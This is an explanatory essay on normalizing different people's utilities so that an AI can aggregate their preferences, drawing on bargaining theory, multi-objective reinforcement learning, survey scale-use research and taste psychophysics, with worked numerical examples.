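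The penalized ideal has the advantage of being less sensitive than the ordinary ideal to policies that the reference policy rarely chooses. Earlier, a policy worth 20 to Ana and 0 to Ben reduced Ben's utility under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, even though the AI might never follow it. If the reference policy would choose it only once in a billion times and β is 1, Ana's penalized ideal stays at 8.92.

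But the penalty already requires a common unit, because β is an amount of utility. If we multiply Ben's utilities by 10 and keep β at 5, his penalized ideal rises from 6.54 to 94.5, or from 65% to 94.5% of his maximum. So the two rules would no longer be independent of the units. We could make each person's β proportional to their range, but the range is what we are trying to estimate.

A better repair is to set the same divergence limit for everyone and compute the most each person could get within it. With a limit of 0.266, Ben could get 7.88 on his original scale and 78.8 on the inflated one. If the limit is a small number κ, the most a person can gain over the reference policy is about √(2κ) times the standard deviation of their utility under that policy. Scaling by this gain therefore brings us back to variance normalization, with the reference policy as the reference distribution.

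Either version also assumes the reference policy is a fair starting point. If that policy gave R zero probability, Ben's ideal could not exceed 5, however weak the penalty. When β is small, a few very good options dominate the average of exp(u/β), so estimating that average from random draws is about as hard as estimating a maximum.

### Updating the ideal during training

Multi-objective reinforcement learning trains an agent to pursue several goals at once. Many of its methods choose the policy that minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from the ideal point, so they need an ideal point before they know what is attainable. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) uses the highest value observed so far for each goal, plus 0.5. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a moving ideal point, for agents that divide a simulated city's resources,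 because the true one is not readily available. *ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which works with language models, builds the ideal point from the highest score that each reward model gives to any response in a dataset.

A policy's utility is an average over its possible outcomes, so the best observed result can differ from the utility of the best policy. If Ben's best policy is a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 20, his ideal is 10, but a running maximum will soon reach 20. Adding a constant such as 0.5 also makes the result depend on the units, since 0.5 is 5% of an ideal of 10 but 0.5% of an ideal of 100.

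A running maximum can also stay too low if training never tries a policy like R, only compromises. Jiang and colleagues train a single policy that takes the weights on the goals as an input. If the training includes weights that put everything on one goal, it also optimizes for one person at a time.

*Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) rescales each goal by the lowest and highest values seen during training, then sets the target for every goal at the same number above 1. With equal weights, equal shortfalls from this target mean equal scores, so the exact number doesn't matter for Ana and Ben. Their result does depend on the lowest values seen. If Z came up even once during training, the bottom of Ben's scale would drop to −40, and equal scores would give Ana 8.4 and Ben 2.

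*A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) uses an upper bound on what each goal could attain. Such a bound is never too low, but it may be looser for some people than for others. With a bound of 15 for Ben and 10 for Ana, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give Ben 6.43, about 1 more than he should get.

### A test on census data

Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, estimate each group's ideal in a setting where the search is easy. They consider a single model that makes predictions for several groups of people, each of which would be best served by a different model. A model's risk for a group is its average prediction error there. They define the group's relative improvement as

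(baseline risk − model's risk) / (baseline risk − lowest attainable risk)

The baseline ignores all information about individuals. In the income example, it predicts the average income for everyone. The method fits a separate model to each group to find that group's lowest attainable risk, then chooses the shared model that makes the smallest relative improvement among the groups as large as possible. If we treat lower risk as higher utility and the baseline as the fallback, this is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, with Imai's tie-breaking rule when there are three or more groups. No group is worse off than with the baseline if the baseline is one of the available models.

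They compared this rule with others on the 2018 American Community Survey, predicting the logarithm of income for full-time workers. They used 50 states, two ways of dividing workers into groups (by sex, or into white and non-white) and four predictors taken one at a time (age, education, marital status and head-of-household status). For each of the 400 resulting configurations, they fitted linear models with 10,001 weightings of the two groups to trace every efficient compromise.

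One group could often gain much more than the other. The ratio of one group's attainable improvement to the other's ranged from 0.04 to 3.48, with a median of 0.80. Only 27% of the configurations had a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25, and in 26% one group could gain more than twice as much as the other.

In North Dakota, the most striking case, age can improve predictions about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. Han and colleagues compared their rule with minimax regret, which minimizes the largest shortfall from any group's own best model and so equalizes the shortfalls across groups.

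| Rule | White workers | Non-white workers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | −74% | 82% |
| Largest minimum relative improvement | 57% | 57% |

Under minimax regret, predictions for white workers are worse than if the model had ignored age. They fall short of their ideal by 174% of their attainable improvement, but that improvement is so small that the shortfall is about the same size as non-white workers' shortfall, which is 18% of theirs. In Hawaii, where age is 3.48 times as useful for white workers as for non-white workers, the same rule achieves 78% of the attainable improvement for white workers and 24% for non-white workers. Using all four predictors together reduced the imbalance in North Dakota, but the ratio was still 0.32.

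The equal percentages follow from the definition of the rule, so they are not evidence that it is fair. But the data show that choosing between equal fractions and equal sacrifices can matter a great deal in practice. Han and colleagues don't claim that their rule is always best, and recommend choosing a rule by deciding which axioms matter in each case.

They also prove a result about estimation error. With high probability, the smallest relative improvement under the model they estimate falls short of the best possible by at most

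(C / Δ) × r

where r is the largest error in measuring any group's risk, Δ is the smallest attainable improvement in any group, and C is a constant. The bound applies only if r is less than a quarter of Δ. Under standard conditions, r shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of observations n in each group grows.

Δ appears in the denominator because a fraction of a small gain is hard to measure. An error of 0.01 in the model's risk changes a group's relative improvement by one percentage point if the group could improve by 1, but by ten points if it could improve by only 0.1. When Δ is a tenth as large, keeping the same bound takes 100 times as much data. Range normalization divides by a similar distance, so under both methods people with little at stake are the hardest to place on a common scale.

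This test largely avoids two of the three errors. A linear model has an exact best fit, so the search can't stop too early, and the survey records incomes directly, so no reward model is needed to estimate them. But predicting people's incomes accurately isn't the same as benefiting them. Han and colleagues also note that their guarantee doesn't extend to models with more parameters than the data can determine, which would include many large neural networks.

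### Bargaining without utilities

*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) avoids estimating an ideal utility. At each step, a mediator proposes an outcome and learns only the direction in which each person would most like to change it, never how much utility anyone gets.

They prove that no method limited to this information can always find the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In their example, the outcome is a number x between 0 and 1. One person's cost is x² and the other's is (1 − x)², and each has a cost of 1 if they fail to agree. Both solutions are at x = 0.5. If the first person's cost is x⁴ instead, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to about 0.62 and the Nash solution to about 0.60. But in both cases the first person always wants to move toward 0 and the second toward 1, so the mediator can't tell the cases apart.

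Gupta and colleagues multiply each person's direction by the distance from the current proposal to that person's favorite outcome, then add the directions. Without this weighting, the two directions would cancel out and the mediator would stay where it started. In the example, the person whose favorite is further away has more influence, and the proposal settles at 0.5 for either cost function. The method requires each person's favorite outcome but not the ideal point. If people can't name their favorite, the mediator can search for it by asking them to compare pairs of outcomes.

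Because the method uses only directions and distances, people can't gain by exaggerating their costs in ways that leave their ranking of outcomes unchanged. In one experiment, ten agents chose positions on a plane, and half of them had their costs squared with the signs preserved. This skewed the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions in favor of that half, but the method still produced a balanced result. However, the method also ignores real differences in how people choose between gambles, which costs of x² and x⁴ can describe.

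The problem of units also remains, because distances depend on how we describe the outcomes. If we describe each outcome in the example by the square root of x, the two favorites are still 0 and 1, but the method chooses the point where the square root is 0.5, or x = 0.25, which is much better for the first person. Gupta and colleagues argue that everyone shares the same space of outcomes, and this is reasonable for positions on a map or shares of a fund. It is less clear what the distance between two AI policies should be.

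In a second experiment, a mediator divided a fund among up to 50 stocks on behalf of ten simulated investors. At every step, it estimated each investor's preferred direction from between 1 and 10,000 comparisons. More comparisons made the result more accurate, and portfolios with more stocks needed more comparisons. Few real investors would answer even a hundred of these at each step. A practical system would probably have to train a model to answer for them, and optimizing against that model could again lead to outcomes they wouldn't value.

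## Asking people to place themselves between best and worst

An AI wouldn't need to search for people's best and worst outcomes if people could report how close they are to each. Survey researchers have asked a question of this kind since the 1960s. In psychologist Hadley Cantril's ladder, respondents picture a ladder with steps numbered from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best, and say which step they are on. The scale is self-anchored, meaning each person decides what the best and worst lives would be.

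*The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth* (Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2024) reports that the polling company Gallup has collected more than 2.5 million answers since 2005. The annual *World Happiness Report* uses these answers to rank countries. Some researchers also apply the same cut-offs to everyone. For example, *The Cantril Ladder as a Measure of Well-Being and Life Satisfaction*, a study of young refugees, counts an answer of 4 or below as "suffering" and 7 or above as "thriving".

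An answer on the ladder is a rough version of range normalization, done in the person's head and multiplied by 10. The range covers whole lives instead of an AI's policies, which helps when people have unequal stakes. In the earlier choice between two hospitals for Ana, she might answer 8 with one and 3 with the other. Ben would answer 7 either way, so his preference would get almost no weight.

### When one person's 7 equals another's

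To compare or average these answers, we have to assume that a given number means the same thing for everyone. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) lists doubts about this assumption, and about whether a person's 6 means the same as it did a year ago, among the main reasons for skepticism about such scales.

Suppose we could measure how good a life is on a common scale from 0 to 100, and that Ana and Ben both have lives worth 60. Ana's worst and best possible lives are worth 0 and 100, and she spaces the steps evenly, so she answers 6. Ben might answer differently for any of these reasons:

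- His endpoints differ. If his worst and best possible lives are worth 20 and 70, he answers 8.
- His spacing differs. If he has the same endpoints as Ana but reserves the upper steps for exceptional lives, so that a life worth 60% of the maximum gets 0.6² of the steps, he answers 3.6, or 4 to the nearest step.
- He reads "possible" differently. If he counts only lives he could still reach, and these are worth between 40 and 70, he answers 6.7, or 7 to the nearest step.

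Ben's answer also depends on his prospects because of how he reads "possible". If a new opportunity raised the best life he could reach to 90, his answer would fall to 4, even though his present life would be the same.

Barrington-Leigh (2024) provides direct evidence that people space the steps differently. It studies people who use only a few of the numbers on a life-satisfaction scale. Education and, to a lesser extent, income predict who does this. Ignoring this habit has made extra income look less valuable than it is, and has contributed to the puzzling finding that education seems to do little for life satisfaction once researchers adjust for income.

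Letting people choose their own endpoints also makes their answers depend on what extremes they know. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, describe a political version in which respondents name their most liberal and most conservative friends and then place themselves between the two. Someone whose friends differ widely in their politics will have a scale that covers a wider range of views than someone whose friends all vote alike. King and colleagues also warn that using extreme examples often makes answers less reliable.

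### What people imagine at the top

Nilsson and colleagues asked 1,581 British adults to rate their lives on one of five versions of the question. The respondents then described what the two ends of the scale meant to them and said which level they would prefer.

On the standard ladder, 17.3% of the words people used for the top were in dictionaries of words about power and money. The share was 6 percentage points lower when the question didn't mention a ladder, and 10.3 points lower when it didn't mention "bottom" and "top" either. It was 12 points lower when 10 stood for the most harmonious life instead of the best possible one. Answers on the standard ladder were also more closely related than answers to the other versions to how people ranked their own position in society.

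These differences don't show that people think mainly about status. Most of the words people used for the top of the standard ladder were in neither dictionary, and the power dictionary includes ordinary words like "own" and "allow". The evidence about the ladder image is the strongest, because Nilsson and colleagues randomly assigned people to the versions with and without it. They tested the other three versions in a separate survey a month later.

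People's preferred levels raise a more serious problem for using the top of the ladder as an anchor. Fewer than a third of the people who saw the standard ladder wanted to be at 10, and the average preferred level was 8.39. The average rose to 8.87 without the ladder image, but most people didn't choose 10 in any version. Nilsson and colleagues have no clear explanation.

If Ana would most like to be at 8, then 10 isn't her best outcome in the sense that range normalization requires. A life she rates at 6 is 75% of the way from the bottom to the level she wants, while a life Ben rates at 6 is only 60% of the way, because he wants a 10.

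### Anchoring vignettes

King and colleagues give everyone the same reference points instead. They quote Amartya Sen's example of how self-ratings can mislead. The Indian state of Kerala has the country's highest life expectancy but also its highest rate of reported illness, while Bihar, which has poor medical services, has the lowest reported rate. People in the United States report still more illness than people in Kerala. If we relied on these reports, we would conclude that Bihar was the healthiest of the three.

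The method uses anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of fictional people:

1. Respondents rate themselves.
2. They rate each of the fictional people on the same scale.
3. Because everybody reads the same descriptions, researchers treat systematic differences in these ratings as differences in how people use the scale.
4. Researchers then work out where each person's self-rating falls relative to that person's own ratings of the vignettes.

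Suppose Ana and Ben rate how easily they can move around, from 0 to 10. They also rate Mary, who jogs 4 km twice a week, an example that *Anchoring Vignettes (II)* quotes from a health survey. We can add Tom, who needs a stick to walk to the corner. The corrected score is

(self − Tom) / (Mary − Tom)

| | Self | Tom | Mary | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 4 | 9 | 0.60 |
| Ben | 6 | 1 | 7 | 0.83 |

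Ana gives herself the higher rating, but she rates everyone generously. Ben rates himself almost as highly as he rates Mary, so the correction puts him ahead of Ana.

This is the formula for range normalization, with Tom and Mary in place of the worst and best outcomes, but Tom and Mary are the same for everyone, whereas Ana's best outcome may be quite unlike Ben's. Scores can also go below 0 or above 1, because someone may be less mobile than Tom or fitter than Mary.

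The formula still assumes that each person spaces the numbers evenly. King and colleagues mostly use questions with a few verbal answers, and their simplest correction records only the order. With two vignettes, a person gets 1 for a self-rating below Tom's, 2 for one equal to it, 3 for one between Tom's and Mary's, 4 for one equal to Mary's and 5 for one above it. This version needs no assumption about spacing, but it can't distinguish Ana from Ben, who would both get 3. It also loses information when someone gives two vignettes the same rating or ranks them in an unexpected order.

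King and colleagues tested the method in 2002 on 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico, asking how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The answers ranged from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". All five vignettes were about people without clean drinking water. They ran from Alison, whose neighbors support an opposition candidate who is likely to win and has promised to act, to Moses, who can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and "suffers in silence".

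The Chinese respondents had more say than the Mexican ones on the uncorrected ratings, but the correction reversed the order. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated themselves lower than Moses. Mexicans had recently voted out their long-ruling party in an election that observers widely considered free and fair, and nothing similar had happened in China. This makes the corrected result much easier to believe, although King and colleagues had no independent measure of political influence to check it against, and the samples came from only a few provinces.

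### Do people read the vignettes alike?

The correction rests on two assumptions. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands a description the same way, apart from random error. It would fail if some people thought that Alison's influence came from elections and others thought it came from personal connections. Response consistency means that people apply the same standards to themselves as to the fictional people. It would fail if someone who felt inferior to Alison required more influence of themselves than of her before calling it "a lot of say".

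King and colleagues tried to meet these assumptions through careful wording and pretesting, and *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* adds methods for evaluating and choosing vignettes. But the economist Angus Deaton argued in 2011 that people may be unable to imagine a situation very different from their own. He also pointed out that we can test response consistency, because people should give themselves the same rating as a fictional person in exactly their situation.

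In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023), people who gave higher average ratings to vignettes also rated their own lives higher, with a correlation of 0.39. The correlation was only 0.12 when people rated shapes and shades instead of vignettes. One explanation is that people fill gaps in a description with details from their own lives, so a happy person imagines the person described as happier. Another is that people use the scale similarly for any question about well-being, in which case the higher correlation is no cause for concern.

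In the main survey, Benjamin and colleagues told people to assume that everything the vignette left out was the same as in their own lives. A second survey dropped this instruction and asked about other people's lives, but the correlations hardly changed. The researchers infer that people fill in the gaps to a similar extent with or without the instruction. If so, clearer instructions alone won't make everyone imagine Mary's life in the same way.

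### Calibration questions

Benjamin and colleagues therefore also use questions that require no imagination, such as how dark a gray circle is. They use the term "calibration question" for any question whose true answer should be the same for everyone. Their survey had 18, in groups of three. Nine were visual questions about the darkness of circles, the curviness of lines and the size of regions on a fictional continent. The other nine were vignettes about memory, access to information, and crime. People answered with the same slider they used to rate their own lives, which ran from 0, the "lowest level possible", to 100, the "highest level possible". After quality checks, the main sample contained 3,358 American workers from an online marketplace.

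Comparing answers to the calibration questions, they found that one person's ratings were roughly a straight-line function of another's. They describe each person's use of the scale by

rating = 60 + shift + stretch × (w − 60)

where w is the average rating that the whole population would give the same thing. The number 60 is their estimate of the point around which people stretch their answers. Someone with a positive shift gives higher ratings in general, while someone with a stretch above 1 uses more of the scale than average.

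| | w = 40 | w = 60 | w = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average user | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Stretch of 1.3 | 34 | 60 | 86 |
| Stretch of 0.7 | 46 | 60 | 74 |
| Shift of 8 | 48 | 68 | 88 |

People in the last three rows are fairly typical. The standard deviation of the shift was about 8 points, and 95% of people had a stretch between 0.4 and 1.6.

If an AI asked people to rate its policies and added up the ratings, the shifts wouldn't affect the decision, but the stretches would. Someone with a stretch of 1.6 would have four times as much weight as someone with a stretch of 0.4, merely because of how they use a slider.

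One could instead rescale each person's ratings to have the same average and spread, which amounts to variance normalization. Benjamin and colleagues object that this fails to distinguish differences in scale use from real differences. If Ana's life is wonderful in some ways and terrible in others, her ratings will be spread out even if she uses the slider exactly as Ben does. Calibration questions help separate the two because everyone rates the same circles.

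Correcting for differences in how people use the scale made little difference to how life satisfaction varied with characteristics such as age and income, but it changed several of the results for anxiety. People's use of the scale differed less around the average answer for life satisfaction than around the average for anxiety. Correcting for both scale use and random error cut the estimated variance in well-being across people by more than half.

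Benjamin and colleagues tested the method on height and weight, which have physical units. After the correction, people's ratings of their own height and weight from 0 to 100 more closely matched the heights and weights they reported. The stretches were fairly stable. When people answered again about seven weeks later, nearly 90% of the variation between them in stretches persisted, compared with about half of the variation in shifts.

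The method is much less useful for correcting one person's answers. Even with 18 questions, the typical error in an individual's estimated stretch was 0.27. Suppose Ben's true stretch is 0.5, so he gives 70 to something the population would rate at 80. If we estimate his stretch at 0.23, the correction gives 103, above the top of the scale. Benjamin and colleagues therefore correct averages, variances and correlations for whole samples instead of individual answers.

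We can't avoid this by using people's demographics instead. King and colleagues offer a version of their method that needs only some people to rate the vignettes, and a statistical model then predicts everyone's scale use from their characteristics. But in Benjamin and colleagues' data, demographics explained only 7% of the variation in shifts and 14% of the variation in stretches. Such a model may help us compare countries or age groups, but we would learn little from it about the difference between Ana and Ben.

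Another limitation is that people may use the slider differently for happiness than for gray circles. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three fifths of the variation in scale use is common to all the questions they studied, so a general correction would not remove the rest. Kaiser (2026), in *Comments on: Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, notes that the method also assumes people perceive the calibration questions alike, but they might see even a circle differently if their screens differ in brightness. The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), in which Kaiser and Alberto Prati evaluate an interim version of the paper, is very favorable. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation package*, however, Kaiser recommends testing the method on more diverse and reliable samples.

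### How a shared top hid differences in taste

Research on taste provides the clearest evidence that matching people's endpoints can hide real differences. About a quarter of Americans can hardly taste PROP, a compound that others find bitter. The psychologist Linda Bartoshuk identified another group, supertasters, who find it extremely bitter and also experience many other tastes more intensely.

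Scales with verbal labels often miss these differences. *Valid across-group comparisons with labeled scales* compares the labels to marks on an elastic ruler, which stretches to fit whatever people are rating. A "very strong" smell of roses, for example, is weaker than a "very strong" headache. The meaning of a label also varies from person to person. Snyder, Prescott and Bartoshuk (2006), in *Modern Psychophysics and the Assessment of Human Oral Sensation*, explain that "very strong taste" refers to a more intense experience for supertasters than for people who can't taste PROP. Treating the label as equal for both groups can shrink, erase or even reverse a real difference between them.

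*Comparing Sensory Experiences Across Individuals* (Bartoshuk 2000) gives an example from 1991 that closely resembles range normalization. Researchers gave everyone the same bitter quinine solution and told them to mark its bitterness at the top of a 150 mm line. People then rated other solutions, including potassium chloride, on the same line. As expected, people who could taste PROP and people who couldn't gave quinine the same average ratings. But those who couldn't taste PROP seemed to find potassium chloride more bitter than the tasters did.

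Invented numbers show how this can happen when both solutions are really more bitter to tasters:

| | Quinine | Potassium chloride |
|---|---|---|
| Nontaster's true intensity | 20 | 15 |
| Taster's true intensity | 60 | 30 |
| Nontaster's mark on the line | 150 mm | 112.5 mm |
| Taster's mark on the line | 150 mm | 75 mm |

Potassium chloride tastes twice as bitter to the taster as to the nontaster. But it is only half as bitter as quinine to the taster, and three quarters as bitter to the nontaster, so when both must rate quinine at 150, the taster gives potassium chloride the lower rating.

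### Comparing a taste with a sound

Bartoshuk's solution is magnitude matching, in which people compare the sensation of interest with an unrelated one. In an interview for the Cade Museum, Bartoshuk describes asking people to adjust a sound until it is as loud as a Pepsi is sweet. Supertasters choose about 90 decibels, while people who can't taste PROP choose about 80. A sound 10 decibels higher seems roughly twice as loud, so Bartoshuk concludes that the drink is twice as sweet to supertasters.

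This requires only that hearing be unrelated to taste, so that the tone is equally loud to both groups on average, even if individuals hear it differently. Like the correction for scale use, the method is therefore more reliable for groups than for individuals. If Ana chose a louder tone than Ben, the drink might taste sweeter to her, or the tone might sound quieter to her.

Finding an unrelated standard can be difficult. Bartoshuk's group first used the saltiness of salt water, but salt also tasted stronger to supertasters, so the comparison understated the differences. An early test with tones had failed to reveal this because the order of the stimuli mattered. Tones probably seemed louder to people who had just tasted something intensely bitter, which hid how much stronger salt tasted to them.

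Anatomical evidence supports the later results. Supertasters tend to have more fungiform papillae, the structures that contain taste buds on the front of the tongue. Snyder and colleagues report that papilla density correlates strongly with taste intensity measured by magnitude matching, but that ordinary category scales give much weaker evidence of the link.

A simpler method extends the scale to every kind of sensation, with "strongest imaginable sensation of any kind" at the top. It gives differences in bitterness similar to those from magnitude matching. In one test that Bartoshuk describes, sensitivity to PROP correlated with the sweetness of sugar at 0.32 on a scale of this type and only 0.09 on a nine-point scale.

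But "imaginable" has the same weakness as "possible" on Cantril's ladder. Snyder and colleagues note that people differ in how intense their imagined experiences are, and suggest using the strongest sensation a person has experienced instead. The scale then depends on the person's history. The Association for Psychological Science's *Measuring Magnitude* argues that a woman who has given birth and rates her pain at 4 is probably in more pain than a man who gives the same rating, because the top of her scale represents a more intense pain.

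Extending the scale doesn't remove all the differences in how people use it, either. *The Relationships Between Common Measurements of Taste Function* found that people who rated PROP as more bitter also tended to rate jars they held as heavier (a correlation of 0.46), even though tasting PROP shouldn't affect how heavy a jar feels.

Researchers have applied both approaches to pain. The Association for Psychological Science's *Measuring Pain With a Flash* describes a patient with a painful chronic illness and a child with a scraped knee who both rate their pain at 7. If they compare their pain with a bright light instead, the patient might still say 7 and the child only 3. In a study of 80 patients at a pain clinic, the average pain rating was 6.13 out of 10 on an ordinary scale and 4.35 on one that covered all sensations. The lower average left more room to report worsening pain, but it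 doesn't show which patients' ratings were wrong.

A light may not be a neutral standard for comparing men and women. *Sex differences in light sensitivity impact on brightness perception* found that 16 men rated a bluish light at 86 out of 100 on average, while 16 women rated it at 68. The two groups gave a warmer light nearly equal ratings, so a general difference in scale use doesn't easily explain the result. But correcting for scale use might not reveal a hidden difference between groups. *Communication of pain intensity and unpleasantness through magnitude ratings* (2023) found that ratings varied with the type of scale, but that this might contribute little to gender differences in pain.

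### From ratings to utilities

Even a perfectly corrected rating isn't a utility in the von Neumann–Morgenstern sense. Suppose Ana rates her life at 10 under P, 4 under Q and 0 under R, but is indifferent between Q and a gamble with a 60% chance of P and a 40% chance of R. Both can be true if she would accept a worse life to avoid the risk of R. Ben's ratings are 0, 5 and 10. The ratings add up to 10 for P, 9 for Q and 10 for R, so Q loses, but it wins if we add up utilities based on their choices between gambles. Better survey questions wouldn't settle which numbers to use, because both sets could be accurate.

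We could apply the idea behind vignettes to gambles. We would describe two outcomes, assign each one the same utility for both people, and use gambles to place everything else, rather than fixing Ana's scale at her own best and worst outcomes. Health economists do this with their scale from death to full health. But this needs a stronger assumption than vignette equivalence. Ana and Ben can agree on exactly how mobile Mary is without caring equally about being able to jog. To use Mary's life as an anchor, we would have to assume that living it would be equally good for each of them, which is the kind of comparison the method was supposed to provide.

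The taste studies show that setting everyone's most intense taste to the same number can misrepresent what people experience. People's best outcomes may likewise not feel equally good, so we shouldn't assume that the 0-to-1 scale measures strength of feeling. But it doesn't follow that supertasters should have more votes on what a cafeteria serves.

We also don't know what could serve the purpose of the tone when we compare preferences. We might ask how long Ana and Ben would listen to an unpleasant noise to get Q instead of R. If Ben would listen for twice as long, he might care more about the policies, or he might mind the noise less. Someone who felt strongly about everything would also dislike the noise more, so the comparison could hide the difference we wanted to measure, as salt did for supertasters.

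People would also have a reason to answer strategically if their ratings determined what an AI did. In the earlier example, Ben rated Tom at 1 and Mary at 7, so the correction divided differences in his ratings by 6. If he claimed that Tom deserved a 5, the correction would divide them by 2, which would triple his weight without changing anything he said about himself.

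## Utilities with no attainable best or worst

Every method that uses a person's best outcome assumes that one exists. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) assigns 1 to a party's best feasible payoff, and *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) starts with both parties' maximums at 1. But someone who always prefers more money to less has no best conceivable outcome. Moral value may have no maximum either. According to *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, philosophers generally assume that things can always get a lot better or a lot worse.

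There are four different ways for a scale to lack a usable top (or bottom):

- Utility has no limit in principle, but resources limit what anyone can get.
- Utility has a limit that policies can approach but never reach.
- Expected utility is infinite, or the AI can make it as high as it likes.
- One value always outweighs another, however much of the other is at stake.

### When the top depends on how much there is

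Suppose Ana and Ben have N units of a resource to divide, and both get a utility of 0 if they don't reach an agreement. Ana's utility from x units is x. Ben's is log(1 + x), so each extra unit is worth less to him than the one before. Ana's highest attainable utility is N, and Ben's is log(1 + N).

If Ana gets a units, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires

a / N = log(1 + N − a) / log(1 + N)

Under relative utilitarianism, an extra unit adds 1/N to Ana's score. If Ben has b units, another one adds 1 / ((1 + b) · log(1 + N)) to his. The total is highest when these are equal, which means that 1 + b = N / log(1 + N). For variance normalization, we can count every division of the N units equally. Ana's share is then:

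| Rule | N = 100 | N = 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Variance normalization | 68% | 71% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 73% | 86% |
| Nash's solution | 77% | 92% |
| Relative utilitarianism | 79% | 93% |

All four rules work here. Ana's share grows with N, but that isn't necessarily a fault, since Ben has less use for extra units when there are plenty. Her share also grows with N under Nash's solution, which doesn't use the ideal point.

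The problem arises when people have to fix their scales before they know how much will ever be available. Suppose Ana and Ben have 100 units today and set the top of each scale by guessing how much there might one day be.

| Guess | Ana's units, Kalai–Smorodinsky | Ana's units, relative utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73 | 79 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 0 |
| 1 million | 99.999 | 0 |

Raising the guess from 100 to a million multiplies the utility of Ana's best outcome by 10,000 but Ben's by only 3. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution then gives Ana almost all the units, because she needs that many to reach the same fraction of her best outcome as Ben does of his. Under relative utilitarianism, a larger guess makes each unit add less to Ana's score, and Ben gets all 100 units once the guess exceeds about 655. Nash's solution gives Ana 77 units whatever the guess.

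In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) raise the same problem for moral theories. On some theories, value grows in proportion to the resources a civilization uses well, while on others it levels off. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realize that the part of the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone who scaled each theory from its worst to its best feasible future would then have had to give theories of the first kind less than a billionth of their previous weight, even in decisions unrelated to distant galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this absurd.

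They find variance normalization more plausible, but it avoids the problem only if the reference distribution stays fixed when the news arrives. If Ana and Ben's reference distribution covered divisions of a million units, variance normalization would also give Ben all 100 of today's units.

### A limit that no policy reaches

Suppose the result is worth 10 − 10/n to Ana if the AI plans for n days before acting, and 0 if it plans forever. Her utility can come as close to 10 as we like without reaching it. Range normalization can still use 10 as the top of her scale, and variance normalization doesn't need a top. But the AI has no best choice, because whenever it stops planning, another day would have been better.

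The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can fail to exist for the same reason. *A model of coopetitive game and the Greek crisis* (2011) allows for this in its definition of the solution. If every feasible outcome can be improved on, the line to the ideal point has no efficient outcome to meet.

A small tolerance solves this. If the AI accepts any policy within 1% of the limit, it stops planning for Ana after 100 days. The tolerance should be a percentage of each person's range, so that it doesn't depend on the units of their utility function.

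### Infinite utilities

Suppose there is a policy worth 1 to Ana, another worth 2, another worth 3, and so on without end. She has no best policy, so range normalization would divide by infinity. *Moral Uncertainty* lists as an advantage of variance normalization that it can still work in such cases, as long as extreme options are rare enough. For example, if the policy worth n has a probability of 1/2^n, the mean and variance of Ana's utility are both 2.

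This depends on how fast the utilities grow. If policy n is worth 1.5^n, her mean is 3 and her mean absolute difference is finite, but her variance is infinite. If policy n is worth 2^n, even the mean is infinite. And even when a finite variance gives us a scale, there may be no best policy to choose, because policy n + 1 may always have a higher total than policy n.

A single policy can also have infinite expected utility, even if every possible outcome has finite utility. In a gamble with a 1/2 chance of utility 2, a 1/4 chance of utility 4, a 1/8 chance of utility 8 and so on, each outcome adds 1 to the expected utility. If such a policy has positive probability in the reference distribution, variance normalization fails too.

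Adding infinite utilities across people creates a further problem. If Ana values an outcome infinitely and Ben dreads it infinitely, the total for any policy that might lead to it is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. *Moral Uncertainty* describes the same problem for weighing moral theories, since for any option there is some theory, however unlikely, on which it is infinitely wrong and another on which it is infinitely right. The book argues that infinite value is already a problem for decisions under ordinary uncertainty, and that whatever solves it there will probably work for moral theories too.

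Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, doubts this and considers two repairs. The first uses surreal numbers, which include infinite quantities that behave more like ordinary ones. Half of such a quantity is smaller than the whole, and subtracting it from itself leaves zero. The totals then make sense, but a one-in-a-trillion chance of an infinite good still outweighs any finite good. The second repair maximizes the chance of an infinite good minus the chance of an infinite evil. Baker objects that this could require giving up a guaranteed, enormous finite good and accepting almost certain, enormous suffering for a tiny chance of an infinite good.

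### Values that always come first

Suppose Ana cares first about her safety, and cares about comfort only when choosing between equally safe policies. Philosophers call this lexical priority, because she ranks policies the way a dictionary orders words, with safety as the first letter. We can describe each policy by a pair of numbers, (safety, comfort), but no single utility function can represent her preferences. They violate the continuity condition, because no amount of comfort makes up for even a tiny loss of safety.

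Ben, who is willing to make trade-offs, has an ordinary utility function. To add his utilities to Ana's, we have to decide which of her two numbers to match them with. If we choose safety, her comfort can only break ties. If we choose comfort, her slightest gain in safety outweighs everything he wants. We can equalize ranges or variances, or apply the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, using either of her numbers, but none of these methods determines which one to use.

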